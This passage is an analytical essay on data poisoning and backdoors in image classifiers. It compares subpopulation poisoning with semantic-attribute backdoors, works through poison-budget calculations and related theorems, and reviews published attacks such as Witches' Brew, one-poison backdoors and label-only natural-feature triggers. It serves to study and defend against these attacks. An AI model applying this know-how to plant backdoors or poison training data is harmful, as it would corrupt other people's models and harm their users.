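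The theorem therefore proves that such weights exist, but not that training on poisoned images would find them. It also covers only the images in the list, so the new weights might still correctly classify a Southwest plane that isn't in it. A participant who can submit any weights could in principle compute W′ and send it to the server, but an attacker who can only contribute images has to rely on ordinary training to produce weights with a similar effect.

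## Whether these are the same attack

When corrupted training data makes a classifier label green cars as birds, some researchers call the attack a backdoor and others call it subpopulation poisoning. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) lists semantic attacks as a type of backdoor, even though the attacker never edits the test image. Another survey, *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), defines backdoor attacks by the attacker's limited access to test inputs and describes a trigger as a pattern that is easy to apply to any input. A green car doesn't fit that description well, because nobody can easily turn a photograph of a horse into one of a green car.

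The green-car experiments used federated learning, while researchers have measured subpopulation poisoning in centralized training. If the two attacks are the same, the centralized measurements should help estimate how much poison the green-car attack needs.

### The case for treating them as one

Suppose a backdoor attacker and a subpopulation attacker both target images of green cars. The backdoor attacker wants the model to label these images "bird" and label all other images correctly. The subpopulation attacker wants the model to misclassify green cars without making new errors on other images. Jagielski and colleagues count any error in the targeted group, but they note that their definition is easy to modify to require a specific label. If that label is "bird", both attackers want the same model, and either could try to get it by adding green cars labelled "bird" to the training data.

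Jagielski and colleagues come close to saying this when they give the 2018 green-car attack as an example of an attack like FeatureMatch, their method for groups defined by annotations. *(A)iSpy* also calls the green-car attack a subpopulation attack. Its attacker trains a separate detector to recognise green cars, which amounts to building F as a program.

The argument assumes that a natural attribute always defines a subpopulation. Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close to one another under some distance function. They allow a distance that is 0 between members of the same group and 1 between members of different groups. The assumption is therefore true but doesn't establish much, because under that distance any set of images qualifies, including ten photographs with nothing in common.

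If distance is measured more strictly, between a trained network's representations, the assumption becomes a claim about the network, and green cars may well be scattered among cars of other colours. Gupta and colleagues think their attacks on small annotated groups in centralized training were limited by a similar problem, the model's failure to generalise the false label across the whole group. This problem would hinder a backdoor on the same group just as much, so it does not distinguish the attacks, but it does mean that results for clusters may not apply to green cars.

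Gupta and colleagues also warn that findings about backdoors with a single trigger may not extend to subpopulations, which can be broader and more diverse. The warning makes sense for backdoors triggered by a patch that looks the same in every image, but it applies less to those triggered by green cars, which vary in shape, shade, angle and lighting like any other natural group.

### One label or any error

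Attack success rate counts only the attacker's label and target damage counts every error, but the two are related. If the group contains no images that really belong to the target class, every image that receives the target label is an error, so

attack success rate ≤ target damage + the clean model's error on the group.

Suppose a clean model misclassifies 5% of green cars, and a backdoor makes the poisoned model classify 95% of them as birds. The target damage is then at least 90 percentage points, so a working green-car backdoor is always a successful subpopulation attack. The reverse doesn't hold, because a subpopulation attack can succeed with any wrong label, while the backdoor attacker needs the label to be "bird".

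Which false label is used could also affect the measured damage. Jagielski and colleagues gave each group the single label that maximized the loss on the poisoned examples. An attacker who needs the label "bird" can't choose this way, and it is hard to say whether a fixed label would make the attack easier or harder.

Still, this is a difference in the attacker's goal, and researchers can change it in either direction. Wang and colleagues describe edge-case backdoors with a chosen target label, but note that their methods extend immediately to attacks without one.

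### Triggers that the attacker brings along

A person can join the group of people in sunglasses by putting on a pair. The attacker in Jagielski and colleagues' threat model cannot do this, because that attacker cannot modify anything the model receives at test time. In their comparison of related work, Jagielski and colleagues say that an existing attack that adds natural content to an image, such as a certain face, requires a test-time modification. By that standard, putting on sunglasses for the camera is also a test-time modification.

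The training data and the resulting model could be identical for a subpopulation attack and a backdoor triggered by a natural attribute. The network's output is the same whether someone wears sunglasses to fool it or to block the sun. The attacks differ in how the attacker uses the model afterwards. If 2% of visitors wear sunglasses, a subpopulation attacker has to settle for errors on that 2%, whereas an impostor using the backdoor can put on sunglasses whenever they need to be misclassified.

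A hat that only the attacker owns causes a more serious problem, because if no ordinary image shows the hat, the group weight w is zero and the target damage is undefined. The poison-to-group ratio is also undefined, since there are no correctly labelled examples to divide by. The definition in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* avoids this problem because it doesn't require the backdoor images to come from the ordinary distribution.

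Jagielski and colleagues' wider classification of poisoning attacks can also include the hat. It describes each attack by two distributions, one on which the attacker wants errors and one on which the model should keep working. In the table, D is the ordinary distribution, and the last row applies their scheme to the hat.

| Attack | Where the attacker wants errors | Where the model should keep working |
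|---|---|---|
| Subpopulation poisoning | D restricted to F(x) = 1 | D restricted to F(x) = 0 |
| Patch backdoor | D with the patch added to each image | D |
| The attacker's own hat | Photographs of people wearing the hat | D |

The hat attack has the same structure as the patch attack, except that someone changes the scene instead of the pixels. In both subpopulation poisoning and the green car attack, the attacked images are already part of D. The argument that the attacks are the same therefore holds for attributes that occur without the attacker's help, but not for features that only the attacker can supply.

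### Rarity is not an attribute

Edge-case backdoors are less clearly the same attack. Wang and colleagues require only that each image be improbable, so the images don't need to share an attribute or even a false label. One edge-case set could contain a blurred frog, a ship seen from above and a truck buried in snow, each with a different false label, which would make it a targeted attack on three images.

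A filter could define rarity by setting F(x) = 1 when an image's density falls below some threshold. The images it selects may have nothing in common except being unlike most of the data, so there may be no single rule for the network to learn. Rarity also depends on the dataset. A Southwest plane is rare in CIFAR-10 but common in photographs from an airport the airline serves, even though its paint is the same in both.

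Wang and colleagues chose rare images that share an attribute, such as planes of one airline. The plane attack is therefore both a semantic-attribute backdoor and a class-targeted subpopulation attack. It is also an edge-case attack because the training data contain few or no correctly labelled examples to counteract the poison.

### The dispute over unseen green cars

Jagielski and colleagues also distinguish their attack from the green-car one because, they say, the green-car attack was not designed to generalise and nobody evaluated it on held-out green cars. In their comparison of related attacks, they mark it as not generalising to new images.

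The August 2019 text of *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* contradicts them on both points. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the backdoor on three held-out green cars and added noise to the training images to help the model generalise.

The criticism is fair if it means that three photographs are too few. Jagielski and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 clusters much better, with an average of about 100 test images per cluster. But their claim that such attacks can harm only the images used to make them is too strong. The held-out results are some evidence against pure memorisation. However, they come from federated learning with a scaled update, and don't show that a green-car backdoor planted through a pooled dataset would generalise equally well.

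The disagreement is about the evidence, not the kind of attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a backdoor that affects all cars of a certain colour, and target damage is averaged over every image in the group, seen or unseen, so both definitions require the attack to work on new images.

### Five cases

The table applies these distinctions to five attacks.

| Case | Who controls the trigger? | Do natural members exist? | What counts as success? | Must it work on unseen members? |
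|---|---|---|---|---|
| A green car | Whoever owns or paints the car | Yes, including 30 in CIFAR-10 | The label "bird" | Yes |
| A Southwest plane | The airline | Yes, but none in CIFAR-10 | The label "truck" | Yes in the experiments, though the formal definition covers only listed images |
| The attacker's own hat | The attacker | No | The attacker's chosen label | Yes, on new photographs of the hat |
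| An unannotated cluster of similar images | Nobody in particular | Yes | Any wrong label | Yes |
| One chosen photograph | Whoever submits the photograph | Only the photograph itself | The attacker's chosen label | No |

If the attacker also demands a particular label for the cluster, its row becomes much the same as the green car's. The remaining difference is that people can recognise a green car, but membership of the cluster depends on one network's representations, so an attacker would struggle to tell an accomplice which images to look for.

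"Natural members" can mean members that exist in the world or members that appear in the training set, and the Southwest plane shows that a group can have the first without the second. Strangers can set off the rule by accident if members exist in the world, but correct labels counteract the poison only when members are also in the training set.

The case of a single chosen photograph seems the most distinct of the five, since the attacker has no interest in any other image. But an attacker can choose several photographs, and then it matters whether they resemble one another.

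### When the chosen images resemble one another

Jagielski and colleagues tested this in centralized training with Witches' Brew, the clean-label attack on chosen images. It makes slight changes to a few correctly labelled training images, so that training on them pushes the network's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the target images with the attacker's label would. The attack minimizes

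1 − cos(g_poison, g_target),

where g_poison is the average gradient of the loss over the poisoned images, and g_target is the average over the target images when they carry the attacker's label. A gradient here is a list that gives, for every parameter, how the loss changes as that parameter changes.

Averaging probably explains why similar targets are easier to attack. If the gradients of 30 targets had equal length and were at right angles to one another, their average would have a cosine of only 1/√30, or about 0.18, with each of them. Even poison that matched the average perfectly would have little effect on any single target. The gradients of similar images are likely to point in similar directions, so the same poison can work on many of them.

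The attacker poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, and could change each colour value by at most 16 out of 255. The experimenters trained eight models to test each attack. On average, an attack hit about four of its 30 targets when the targets came from one cluster within a class, and about two when they were random members of a class. The share of targets hit varied widely among the 24 attacks of each kind.

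| Attacks included in the average | Targets from one cluster | Random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Single most successful attack | 95.1% | 30.0% |
| Five most successful | 38.2% | 15.3% |
| Ten most successful | 26.4% | 11.4% |
| All 24 | 13.4% | 7.2% |

These averages imply that the 14 least successful attacks hit about 4% of their targets in both conditions. The whole advantage of clustering came from the ten most successful attacks, and more than two-fifths of it came from the best one. In some clusters, almost all the images evidently change label together, but this did not happen in most of the clusters tested.

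An experiment with influence functions gave similar results. An influence function estimates how changing a training example would alter the trained model's loss on a test image. An attacker can use this estimate to adjust the training image's pixels. In 2017 Koh and Liang used the method against 30 photographs of one author's dog, with a success rate of 53%. Jagielski and colleagues attacked ten random sets of 30 dog photographs and ten sets drawn from clusters, using a single poisoned image each time. The best attack in each condition changed the label of all 30 targets. The five best attacks averaged 60% for clustered sets and 24% for random ones. Excluding the best attack in each condition, the other four averaged 50% and 5%.

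Clustered sets also needed fewer optimization steps before every target changed label, 250 compared with 380 for random sets. But the averages imply that every target changed label in only one random set, so the 380 comes from a single run.

Both experiments counted success only on the images for which the attacker had made the poison. They show that the classifier's output is easier to change on several images at once when those images are similar, but not that it also changed on other images in the cluster.

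*Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) did test unseen images, again in centralized training. The targets were individual cars, each photographed about 100 times from all sides. When the attacker had one view of a car, the Witches' Brew attack succeeded mainly on views from similar angles. With ten views and 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, it caused the intended error on an average of 64% of the unseen views across four networks. Networks trained without the poison made that error on at most 1.1%.

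They raised the average to 83% by matching the size of the gradients as well as their direction. A network has little left to learn from correctly labelled images, so their gradients are small, and poison whose gradients match only in direction may change the network too little. Their version minimizes the product of the squared distance between the two gradients and the quantity that Witches' Brew minimizes.

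Chen, Zhao and colleagues then replaced the car with a species of bird and gave the attacker 20 photographs. They call this subpopulation poisoning because the targets were now different animals. On unseen birds of the species, Witches' Brew succeeded 40% of the time and their own version 62%, averaged over the same four kinds of network. An attack designed for one photograph could thus make networks assign a chosen false label to members of a natural group, even though every poisoned training image kept its correct label. The bird results are less certain than the car results because they lack a clean-model error rate, and a CIFAR-10 network may misclassify some photographs of an unfamiliar species even without poisoning.

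## Why the number of poisoned examples depends on the size of the group

When an attacker adds green cars labelled "bird" to a dataset that already has green cars labelled "car", the two sets of labels contradict each other. A short calculation roughly estimates how many poisoned images the attacker needs to make the model classify green cars as birds. It assumes centralized training, where every image is used equally often.

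Suppose the dataset has m correctly labelled members of a group and p poisoned ones, all with the same false label, and the network can't tell the two kinds apart. It then has to give every member the same probabilities. Let q be the probability of the target label, with the remaining 1 − q on the true label. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the attached label, the group contributes

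loss = −p ln q − m ln(1 − q).

Raising q lowers the loss on the poisoned images and increases it on the correct ones. The slope, −p/q + m/(1 − q), is zero at

q = p/(m + p),

so the best the network can do is to match the poisoned share of the group. The table applies this to the 30 green cars in CIFAR-10.

| Poisoned images added | Poison-to-group ratio | Probability of "bird" | Label returned |
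|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 25% | Car |
| 30 | 1 | 50% | Tie |
| 60 | 2 | 67% | Bird |

A classifier returns its most probable label, so in this model 29 poisoned images change no predictions, while 31 change the prediction for every green car. The other 49,970 images don't appear in the formula. The number of possible labels doesn't matter as long as the attacker uses only one false label. Splitting 60 poisoned images evenly between "bird" and "frog" would produce a three-way tie with the correct label.

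Real networks don't switch this abruptly. A large network can usually memorise each training image individually, whether poisoned or correctly labelled, so the attack's success depends on how the network labels new green cars. If it copied the label of the most similar training image, and the poisoned and correct green cars were equally varied, it would label about 25% of new green cars as birds after 10 poisoned images and 67% after 60. The same fraction, p/(m + p), now gives the attack success rate instead of a probability, and the rate rises gradually with no threshold at 30. Neural networks presumably behave somewhere between these two extremes.

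### Adding images or relabelling them

Because relabelling also removes correct examples, changing the labels of 15 of the 30 green cars already produces a tie, and changing 16 gives the attacker a majority. To reach a ratio of r by relabelling, the attacker has to change

r × m/(1 + r)

labels, a formula that Gupta and colleagues use to set the strength of their attacks.

| Ratio wanted | Images to add | Labels to change | Correct green cars left after relabelling |
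|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 120 | 24 | 6 |

Two studies can therefore report the same ratio for different attacks. At a ratio of 2, Jagielski and colleagues, who add images, would train on 90 green cars, while Gupta and colleagues, who relabel existing images, would train on 30. Relabelling therefore gives the network fewer examples from which to learn what the poisoned images have in common. The attackers also need different kinds of access. Anyone whose photographs end up in the dataset can add images, but only someone who handles the dataset, such as a labelling contractor, can change labels.

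### A theorem about the smallest group

Jagielski and colleagues use this kind of counting to prove a theorem, which they present as showing that some learning methods can't be defended. The data come from k groups that don't overlap, each example has one of two labels, and the learner knows which group each example belongs to. For each group, the learner looks only at that group's labels and assigns the majority label to every member, since that makes the fewest mistakes there.

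According to the theorem, an attacker can change the learner's output with probability greater than one half by adding at most n/k examples to any dataset of n examples. The theorem also gives a bound based on the weight w of the smallest group. With probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2), fewer than 2wn added examples are enough.

The attack in the proof copies every member of the smallest group and flips the labels of the copies. When n images are divided into k groups, the smallest group can't be larger than the average, so the attack needs at most n/k poisoned examples. This bound depends heavily on the number of groups. For 50,000 images, it is 500 with 100 groups and falls to 30 only with about 1,667 groups.

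The 2wn bound uses the group's expected size. Green cars make up w = 30/50,000 = 0.0006 of CIFAR-10, so

2wn = 2 × 0.0006 × 50,000 = 60.

The factor of 2 only allows for chance in how the dataset was drawn. It doesn't mean that each correct green car requires two poisoned ones. A group with an expected size of 30 will almost never have more than 60 members, so 60 flipped copies are almost always enough to match it. Someone who has counted the green cars and found 30 doesn't need this allowance.

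The proof in the appendix also has two small errors. First, copying the whole group with flipped labels produces only a tie, and a learner that breaks ties in favour of the original label would not change its answer. The attacker needs one more poisoned example, which makes 31 in the green-car case and n/k + 1 in the general bound. Second, the stated probability is slightly too optimistic. The proof uses the Chernoff bound, which limits how far a random count is likely to stray from its average, but with 2δ in a denominator where the usual form has 2 + δ. The usual form gives a probability of 1 − exp(−wn/3). For green cars, this raises the upper limit on the chance of failure from about one in 3 million to one in 22,000, which hardly matters in practice.

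The theorem covers only the smallest group, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who has chosen green cars when some other group is smaller. Gupta and colleagues prove a version for any group, in which the attacker relabels examples. Their bound is also 2wn, where w is now the weight of the chosen group, and it uses the usual form of the Chernoff inequality. For green cars the bound is 60 relabelled images, but there are only 30 to relabel. Their proof only requires relabelling more than half of the group, which here means at least 16 images.

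### Where neural networks depart from the assumptions

The theorem's learner is given the groups, whereas a neural network is given pixels and has to learn whether to treat green cars differently from red ones. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that some simpler methods, and certain wide, shallow networks, decide group by group. That neural networks in general do so is a conjecture with some experimental support. They also acknowledge that their attacks, none of which reduced a group's accuracy to zero, don't fully fit the conjecture.

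Gupta and colleagues treat the assumption as a matter of degree, calling a learner δ-local if the distribution of its predictions for any one example differs by at most δ from the distribution for the example's whole group. Their theorem covers only δ = 0, but they argue without proof that small values should behave similarly. They expect larger models to have smaller δ because they memorise more.

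They illustrate this with artificial points in a plane, arranged in clusters. When they added two poisoned points for every correct one in a chosen cluster, the boundary of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, hardly moved because correctly labelled points in neighbouring clusters held it in place. A network with two layers of 300 units bent its boundary around the poisoned cluster. In their experiments on internet comments, poisoning one group of 314 comments, again at a ratio of 2, lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points in the smallest language model and by 82 in a larger one, although the formula p/(m + p) has the same value for both.

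The formula also can't explain why the smallest annotated groups were so hard to attack. If only the ratio mattered, a group of 300 faces would be as vulnerable as one of 3,000. Gupta and colleagues found that below a certain group size their attacks had little effect, whatever the ratio or the model. They conclude that attacks on small groups defined by annotations appear infeasible, which is probably too strong as a general claim. Their attacks relabelled images, so at a ratio of 2 the smallest CelebA group, with 226 faces, supplied only 151 poisoned examples. An attacker who adds images could supply many more. Still, their finding is a good reason not to expect 31 green cars to be enough.

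### Green cars and green frogs

A classifier with two features shows how images outside the group affect the outcome. Let "car" be 1 if the image shows a car and 0 otherwise, and let "green" be 1 if the main object is green. The classifier decides between "bird" and "not bird" with the score

score = b + u × car + v × green,

and answers "bird" when the score is positive. Suppose first that the clean data contain only birds and cars, none of the birds are green, and training has produced b = 2, u = −4 and v = 0. Birds then score 2 and all cars score −2.

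To make the classifier label green cars as birds, poisoning only has to raise one weight, v, to 3. Green cars then score 2 − 4 + 3 = 1. Red cars still score −2 because their value for "green" is 0, so v doesn't affect their score.

Now add green frogs with the correct label, "not bird". The classifier has to satisfy four conditions:

| Image | Wanted answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | Bird | b > 0 |
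| Red car | Not bird | b + u < 0 |
| Green car (poisoned) | Bird | b + u + v > 0 |
| Green frog | Not bird | b + v < 0 |

Adding the conditions for birds and green cars gives 2b + u + v > 0, but adding those for red cars and frogs gives 2b + u + v < 0. No weights satisfy both, so the attack can't succeed without errors on birds, red cars or frogs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of frogs, many of them green, so a few dozen poisoned cars would probably affect the weights too little for the attack to succeed, even if they far outnumbered the correctly labelled green cars.

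A third feature that equals 1 only for objects that are both green and cars would remove the conflict. Neural networks can build such combinations in their intermediate layers, which is presumably one reason larger models are easier to poison. A classifier with a separate score for each of ten labels can also reduce the conflict by raising the score for "frog" on green animals at the same time. In both cases the poison has to change more than one weight. If the network relies on "green" alone, the frogs counteract the poison much as correctly labelled green cars do.

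### Why groups of similar size differ in cost

Rose and colleagues measured how much a group's surroundings matter, using linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a straight boundary and penalise points on the wrong side or too close to it. They generated 1,430 artificial datasets of points in a plane, varying the distance between the classes and the share of random labels. They divided each dataset into 16 clusters and attacked the members of one class in each cluster. This left 12,317 groups after they excluded those in which a clean model already misclassified at least half the points. They also attacked 2,736 groups in the census records, using 15,682 training examples. Their attacker could place poisoned points anywhere.

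In one artificial dataset with well-separated classes, the number of poisoned points needed ranged from just over 5% of the clean training set for the easiest group to attack to just under 36% for the hardest. Two of the groups were about equally large and equally far from the decision boundary, and the clean model classified both perfectly, but one took twice as many poisoned points to attack as the other. Where the classes overlapped, most groups could be attacked with few poisoned points. In one such dataset of 2,000 points, the hardest group to attack required only 70.

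The green-car example helps explain why the number of poisoned examples needed correlated strongly with the loss gap between the clean model and the best model that errs on the group, but not with group size. If the data contains no frogs, a classifier can get green cars wrong and everything else right, so the gap is small. Once frogs are added, any linear classifier that calls green cars birds also misclassifies other images, and the gap grows with the number of images it gets wrong.

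Rose and colleagues plot these correlations but give no coefficients, so it is hard to say exactly how strong they are. Part of the relationship may also come from their method. Their attack starts from a target model that makes errors on the group, then adds points that steer training towards that model. In one example, attacking the same group took 87 points with a well-chosen target model and 647 with another that fitted the clean data less well. Rose and colleagues measured the loss gap with target models of the same kind, so the gap and the number of poisoned points aren't fully independent. A different attack might show a weaker link.

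There was also a simpler pattern in the census records, where every attacked group consisted of people with low incomes. Among groups of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, attacks generally needed fewer poisoned examples when more people with the same description had high incomes. This makes sense because those high-income records already carry the label the attacker wants. But the number needed still varied widely among groups where 20–30% of the people matching the description had high incomes.

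These results come from linear classifiers, which often can't treat a group separately, so they don't really contradict the count of correct examples. A network flexible enough to do so can call green cars birds while being wrong only about the 30 correctly labelled green cars. The loss gap then comes from those images alone, so the size of the group matters again.

### Groups with no correct examples

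With m = 0, the formula gives the target label a probability of 100% after a single poisoned image. This applies to a hat that only the attacker owns, and perhaps to purple cars. The poison still has to overcome what the network infers from similar images, such as cars of other colours. In the two-feature example, with "purple" in place of "green", it must overcome a score of −2. Adding more red cars could make that score more negative, but no clean image directly opposes a positive weight on "purple".

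One poisoned example can be enough under the right conditions, as Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove. Earlier proofs had required an attacker who knew all the training data or could add a large number of poisoned examples. Here the attacker needs only general facts, such as the size of the dataset, the training method and a limit on how long the input vectors are. For a linear classifier that minimizes

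½ × (length of the weight vector)² + C × (total loss),

suppose the poisoned example points in a direction that no clean example uses. Then only the poison affects the weight in that direction, and a length of more than 1/√C is enough to plant the backdoor. Predictions on clean data don't change at all.

The poisoned example must be much longer if clean images overlap with it even slightly. If the cosine between the poisoned example and any clean one can be as large as τ, and clean examples have length at most R, the proof requires a poisoned example longer than about nτR. With 50,000 images and a cosine of 0.01, that is 500 times the length of the longest clean image, which no image file can hold because pixel brightness has a maximum. This is a worst case, and Peinemann and colleagues report that far shorter examples achieved a 100% attack success rate on standard datasets, including CIFAR-10.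 They also extend the proof to multi-layer networks, under further assumptions. But their attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned example to the input at test time, which is impossible with the colour of a car. A photograph of a purple car also overlaps a great deal with other photographs of cars. The result therefore shows that no fixed minimum above one poisoned example applies to every backdoor, but we can infer little from it about natural attributes.

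Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, study the trade-off between the amount of poison and the strength of the trigger. Their data form two Gaussian clouds, one per class. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those points by a distance s in the trigger's direction and gives them the other label. No correctly labelled points receive this shift. For a fixed attack success rate and small π, the strength needed is

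- proportional to 1/√π in a linear model, where the poison tilts the weights by an amount proportional to πs, and a triggered point that lies s further along changes the score by πs²;
- proportional to 1/π^(1/4) in a model that also learns a squared feature in the trigger's direction, where the change in score is proportional to πs⁴.

With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong in the linear model but only about three times as strong in the model that learns features. An attacker who uses a natural attribute can't adjust its strength, so a weaker attribute requires more poison. An attribute half as distinctive would need four times as much in the linear model and sixteen times as much in the model that learns features. This suggests that the choice of attribute matters a great deal, although the theory concerns a single artificial neuron. Seddik and Seddik's main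 test on image data used points drawn from Gaussian distributions fitted to the images, rather than the images themselves.

How distinctive a trigger is depends on how much clean images already vary in the same direction. Seddik and Seddik's formula divides the shift by the spread of the clean data, which implies that a trigger needs less poison in a direction with little natural variation, although they write the opposite. The formula also agrees better with the one-poison proof, where unused directions are the easiest to exploit. Cars come in many colours, so a shift towards green may not stand out much, while a marking that cars almost never have should need less poison.

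Seddik and Seddik link their theory to an experiment on language models in which the number of poisoned documents needed hardly grew with the size of the training corpus. Their formulas don't quite explain this, because at a fixed trigger strength they require a fixed share of the data to be poisoned. A dataset ten times as large would therefore need ten times as many poisoned examples. The simple count for green cars also suggests that the number needed grows with the dataset, since a dataset ten times as large would normally contain ten times as many correctly labelled green cars.

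## Poison budgets measured in centralized training

In centralized training, Chen and colleagues planted a sunglasses backdoor with about 0.007% poison, while Wenger and colleagues used 25%. The counts were much closer, at 40 and about 140 photographs, because Chen and colleagues' dataset was about a thousand times as large.

### Three ways to state one budget

Suppose an attacker adds p poisoned images to a training set of n clean images, m of which are correctly labelled members of the attacked group. A paper can report the budget as the count p, the poison share p/(n + p), or the poison-to-group ratio r = p/m.

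In the UTKFace collection of face photographs, Jagielski and colleagues raised the error on one cluster of faces by 50 percentage points, using one poisoned image for every correct one.

| Unit | Calculation | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Count | p | 29 images |
| Poison share | 29 / (7,000 + 29) | 0.41% |
| Poison-to-group ratio | 29 / 29 | 1 |

Half of the labels within the group were false, but the poisoned share of the training set is tiny because the group is tiny. For small groups, this share is roughly r × w, where r is the ratio and w is the group weight, so an attack on a group half the size would appear twice as efficient at the same ratio.

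The choice of unit matters most when someone extrapolates to a larger dataset. In a collection of 7 million faces with the same mix of people, this group would have 29,000 members. The ratio of poisoned images to group members would then be 0.001 with the same 29 poisoned images, and the attack would very likely fail. Keeping the ratio at 1 would take 29,000 poisoned images, again 0.41% of the dataset. If the trigger is a hat that only the attacker owns, there is no ratio to preserve, and the number of poisoned images is probably the better guide.

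Some papers use a fourth unit, the share of each source class. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a budget of 0.5% per source class. The attack works on images of every class, so the overall share is also close to 0.5%. If the only source class were CIFAR-10's 5,000 cars, the same budget would be 25 images, or 0.05% of the dataset.

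### Damage at three ratios

Jagielski and colleagues measured damage at ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2, with 25,000 clean training images for CIFAR-10 and 7,000 for UTKFace. The table gives the average target damage for the five worst-hit clusters in each network, with the approximate poison share in brackets.

| Dataset and network | Average group size | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 121 | 16.3% (0.24%) | 32.7% (0.48%) | 48.0% (0.96%) |
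| CIFAR-10, large | 181 | 29.4% (0.36%) | 61.6% (0.72%) | 62.7% (1.43%) |
| UTKFace, small | 48 | 9.4% (0.34%) | 13.2% (0.68%) | 33.5% (1.35%) |
| UTKFace, large | 38 | 24.4% (0.27%) | 38.5% (0.54%) | 43.2% (1.08%) |

The shares are approximate because the paper averages group sizes over the three ratios, and the worst five clusters can differ between ratios.

A learner that took a majority vote within each group would show no damage at r = 0.5 and total damage at r = 2. The networks behaved much more like the other simple model, which gives each new image the label of its most similar training image. That model predicts errors on 33%, 50% and 67% of the group at the three ratios. Only one of the twelve averages in the table exceeds its prediction, the 61.6% for the large CIFAR-10 network. But the averages cover only the five worst of 100 clusters, so the error rate in a typical cluster is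 presumably well below the prediction.

Doubling the poison from r = 1 to r = 2 increased the damage a lot in the small networks and much less in the large ones. In the large UTKFace network, damage to the single worst cluster fell from 50.0% to 45.5%. Jagielski and colleagues attribute such reversals to the fact that training is unpredictable when the loss function is not convex, meaning that it can have many separate low points. With so few test images per cluster, chance could also explain a difference of this size.

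Average damage was lower for a less extreme selection of clusters. Another UTKFace experiment used ten selected clusters to compare methods of making poison. Label flipping in the large network caused average damage of 13.4%, 23.5% and 31.8% at the three ratios, compared with 21.8%, 32.9% and 40.5% for the ten worst clusters. An attacker who has already chosen a target should probably expect damage closer to the lower figures, or even less.

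Attackers can also do more damage with fewer poisoned images if they craft them better, at least in the small UTKFace network. At r = 0.5, the slow method that adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images caused 23.8% damage on those ten clusters. Plain label flipping caused only 12.2% at r = 2, with four times as many images. A skilled attacker may therefore need fewer images than a count obtained by label flipping suggests.

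### Was it 126 images or 144?

According to the paper's introduction, 126 poisoned points caused a 74% classification error on one CIFAR-10 subpopulation, but that budget is hard to confirm from the results. The matching row is the worst cluster in the large network, with target damage of 73.8% at r = 1 and 74.2% at r = 2, and its listed group size is 144.0.

One explanation is that the worst cluster at r = 1 had 126 members, while 144 is the average over the worst clusters at all three ratios. Another is a mix-up with the small network's row, where the average size is 126.8 but damage never exceeds 53.5%. At a ratio of 1, the poison share would be 0.50% with 126 images or 0.57% with 144, so the discrepancy hardly matters. At a ratio of 2, a group of 144 would mean 288 poison images, or 1.1%.

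The census results have a similar problem. The paper reports 66.7% damage at r = 2 with 48 poisoned points, but the average group size in that row is 48.3, so a ratio of 2 should mean about 97 points. The ratios in these experiments are more trustworthy than the counts.

### Do larger models need less poison?

The large networks in the table were more accurate on clean data than the small ones, and also easier to poison. The large networks had a clean accuracy of 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and 96.3% on UTKFace, compared with 80.3% and 84.6% for the small ones. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn boundaries that are more specific to each subpopulation.

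These comparisons do not isolate the effect of network size. The small CIFAR-10 network started from random parameters, while the large one was pretrained on ImageNet. Both UTKFace networks were VGG16, but training adjusted only the last layer of one, about 8,000 parameters, and all 134 million parameters of the other, so that comparison varied how much of the network could adapt to the poison.

Gupta and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on CelebA with three networks from one family, ResNet18, ResNet50 and ResNet101, which have 11, 26 and 45 million parameters. At r = 1, average target damage was no higher in the largest network than in the smallest. At r = 2, it was 22% higher. This seems to be a relative increase, so damage of 20% would become about 24%. For models that classify internet comments, the increases were 27% at r = 1 and 45% at r = 2. For models of census records, they were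 82% and 89%.

The effect of network size was weakest on images. This may be because even ResNet18 has about 70 parameters for every CelebA training image and can fit exceptions. Group size also matters. Damage differed by only one percentage point between the networks for the largest groups at r = 2, probably because poisoning groups that large means relabelling a substantial part of the dataset. CelebA's largest group has 60,026 of the 162,770 training images, and a ratio of 2 requires false labels on about 40,000 of them, a quarter of the dataset.

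Wang and colleagues found the same trend in federated learning, where wider networks learned the Southwest Airlines backdoor more easily. They also tested a tweet sentiment classifier at widths of 25, 50, 100 and 200 units. The backdoor was easy to plant at 100 units and above, and harder below that. Because they varied the network but not the number of poisoned examples, the tests don't measure how much less poison a larger model needs.

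The 2026 attack by Xu and colleagues succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images with every architecture they tried, from the compact EfficientNet-B0 to the vision transformer ViT-B-16. Success rates this high leave little room for models to differ, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of model size, though it suggests that size matters less when the trigger is very easy to learn.

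### A natural feature chosen by a network

Xu and colleagues study an attacker who labels images for someone else's dataset and can change labels but not pixels. To choose a trigger, the attacker uses a set of neural networks to search for a natural feature that another network will learn from very few examples.

A generator redraws each image in one of two versions, depending on a switch c that is 0 or 1. A recogniser tries to work out the value of c from the redrawn image, and a discriminator tries to tell redrawn images from real ones. Training minimizes

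L = L_GAN + λ × L_info,

where L_GAN is large when the redrawn images look unlike real ones and L_info is large when the recogniser can't tell the two versions apart. The weight λ sets the balance. The networks also receive each image's true class, which pushes them towards a feature that has nothing to do with the class, such as the colour of the background.

The attacker then runs the recogniser on the real training images and gives the target label to those that most resemble version 1. Once the classifier is in use, the attacker passes an image through the generator with c = 1 before submitting it.

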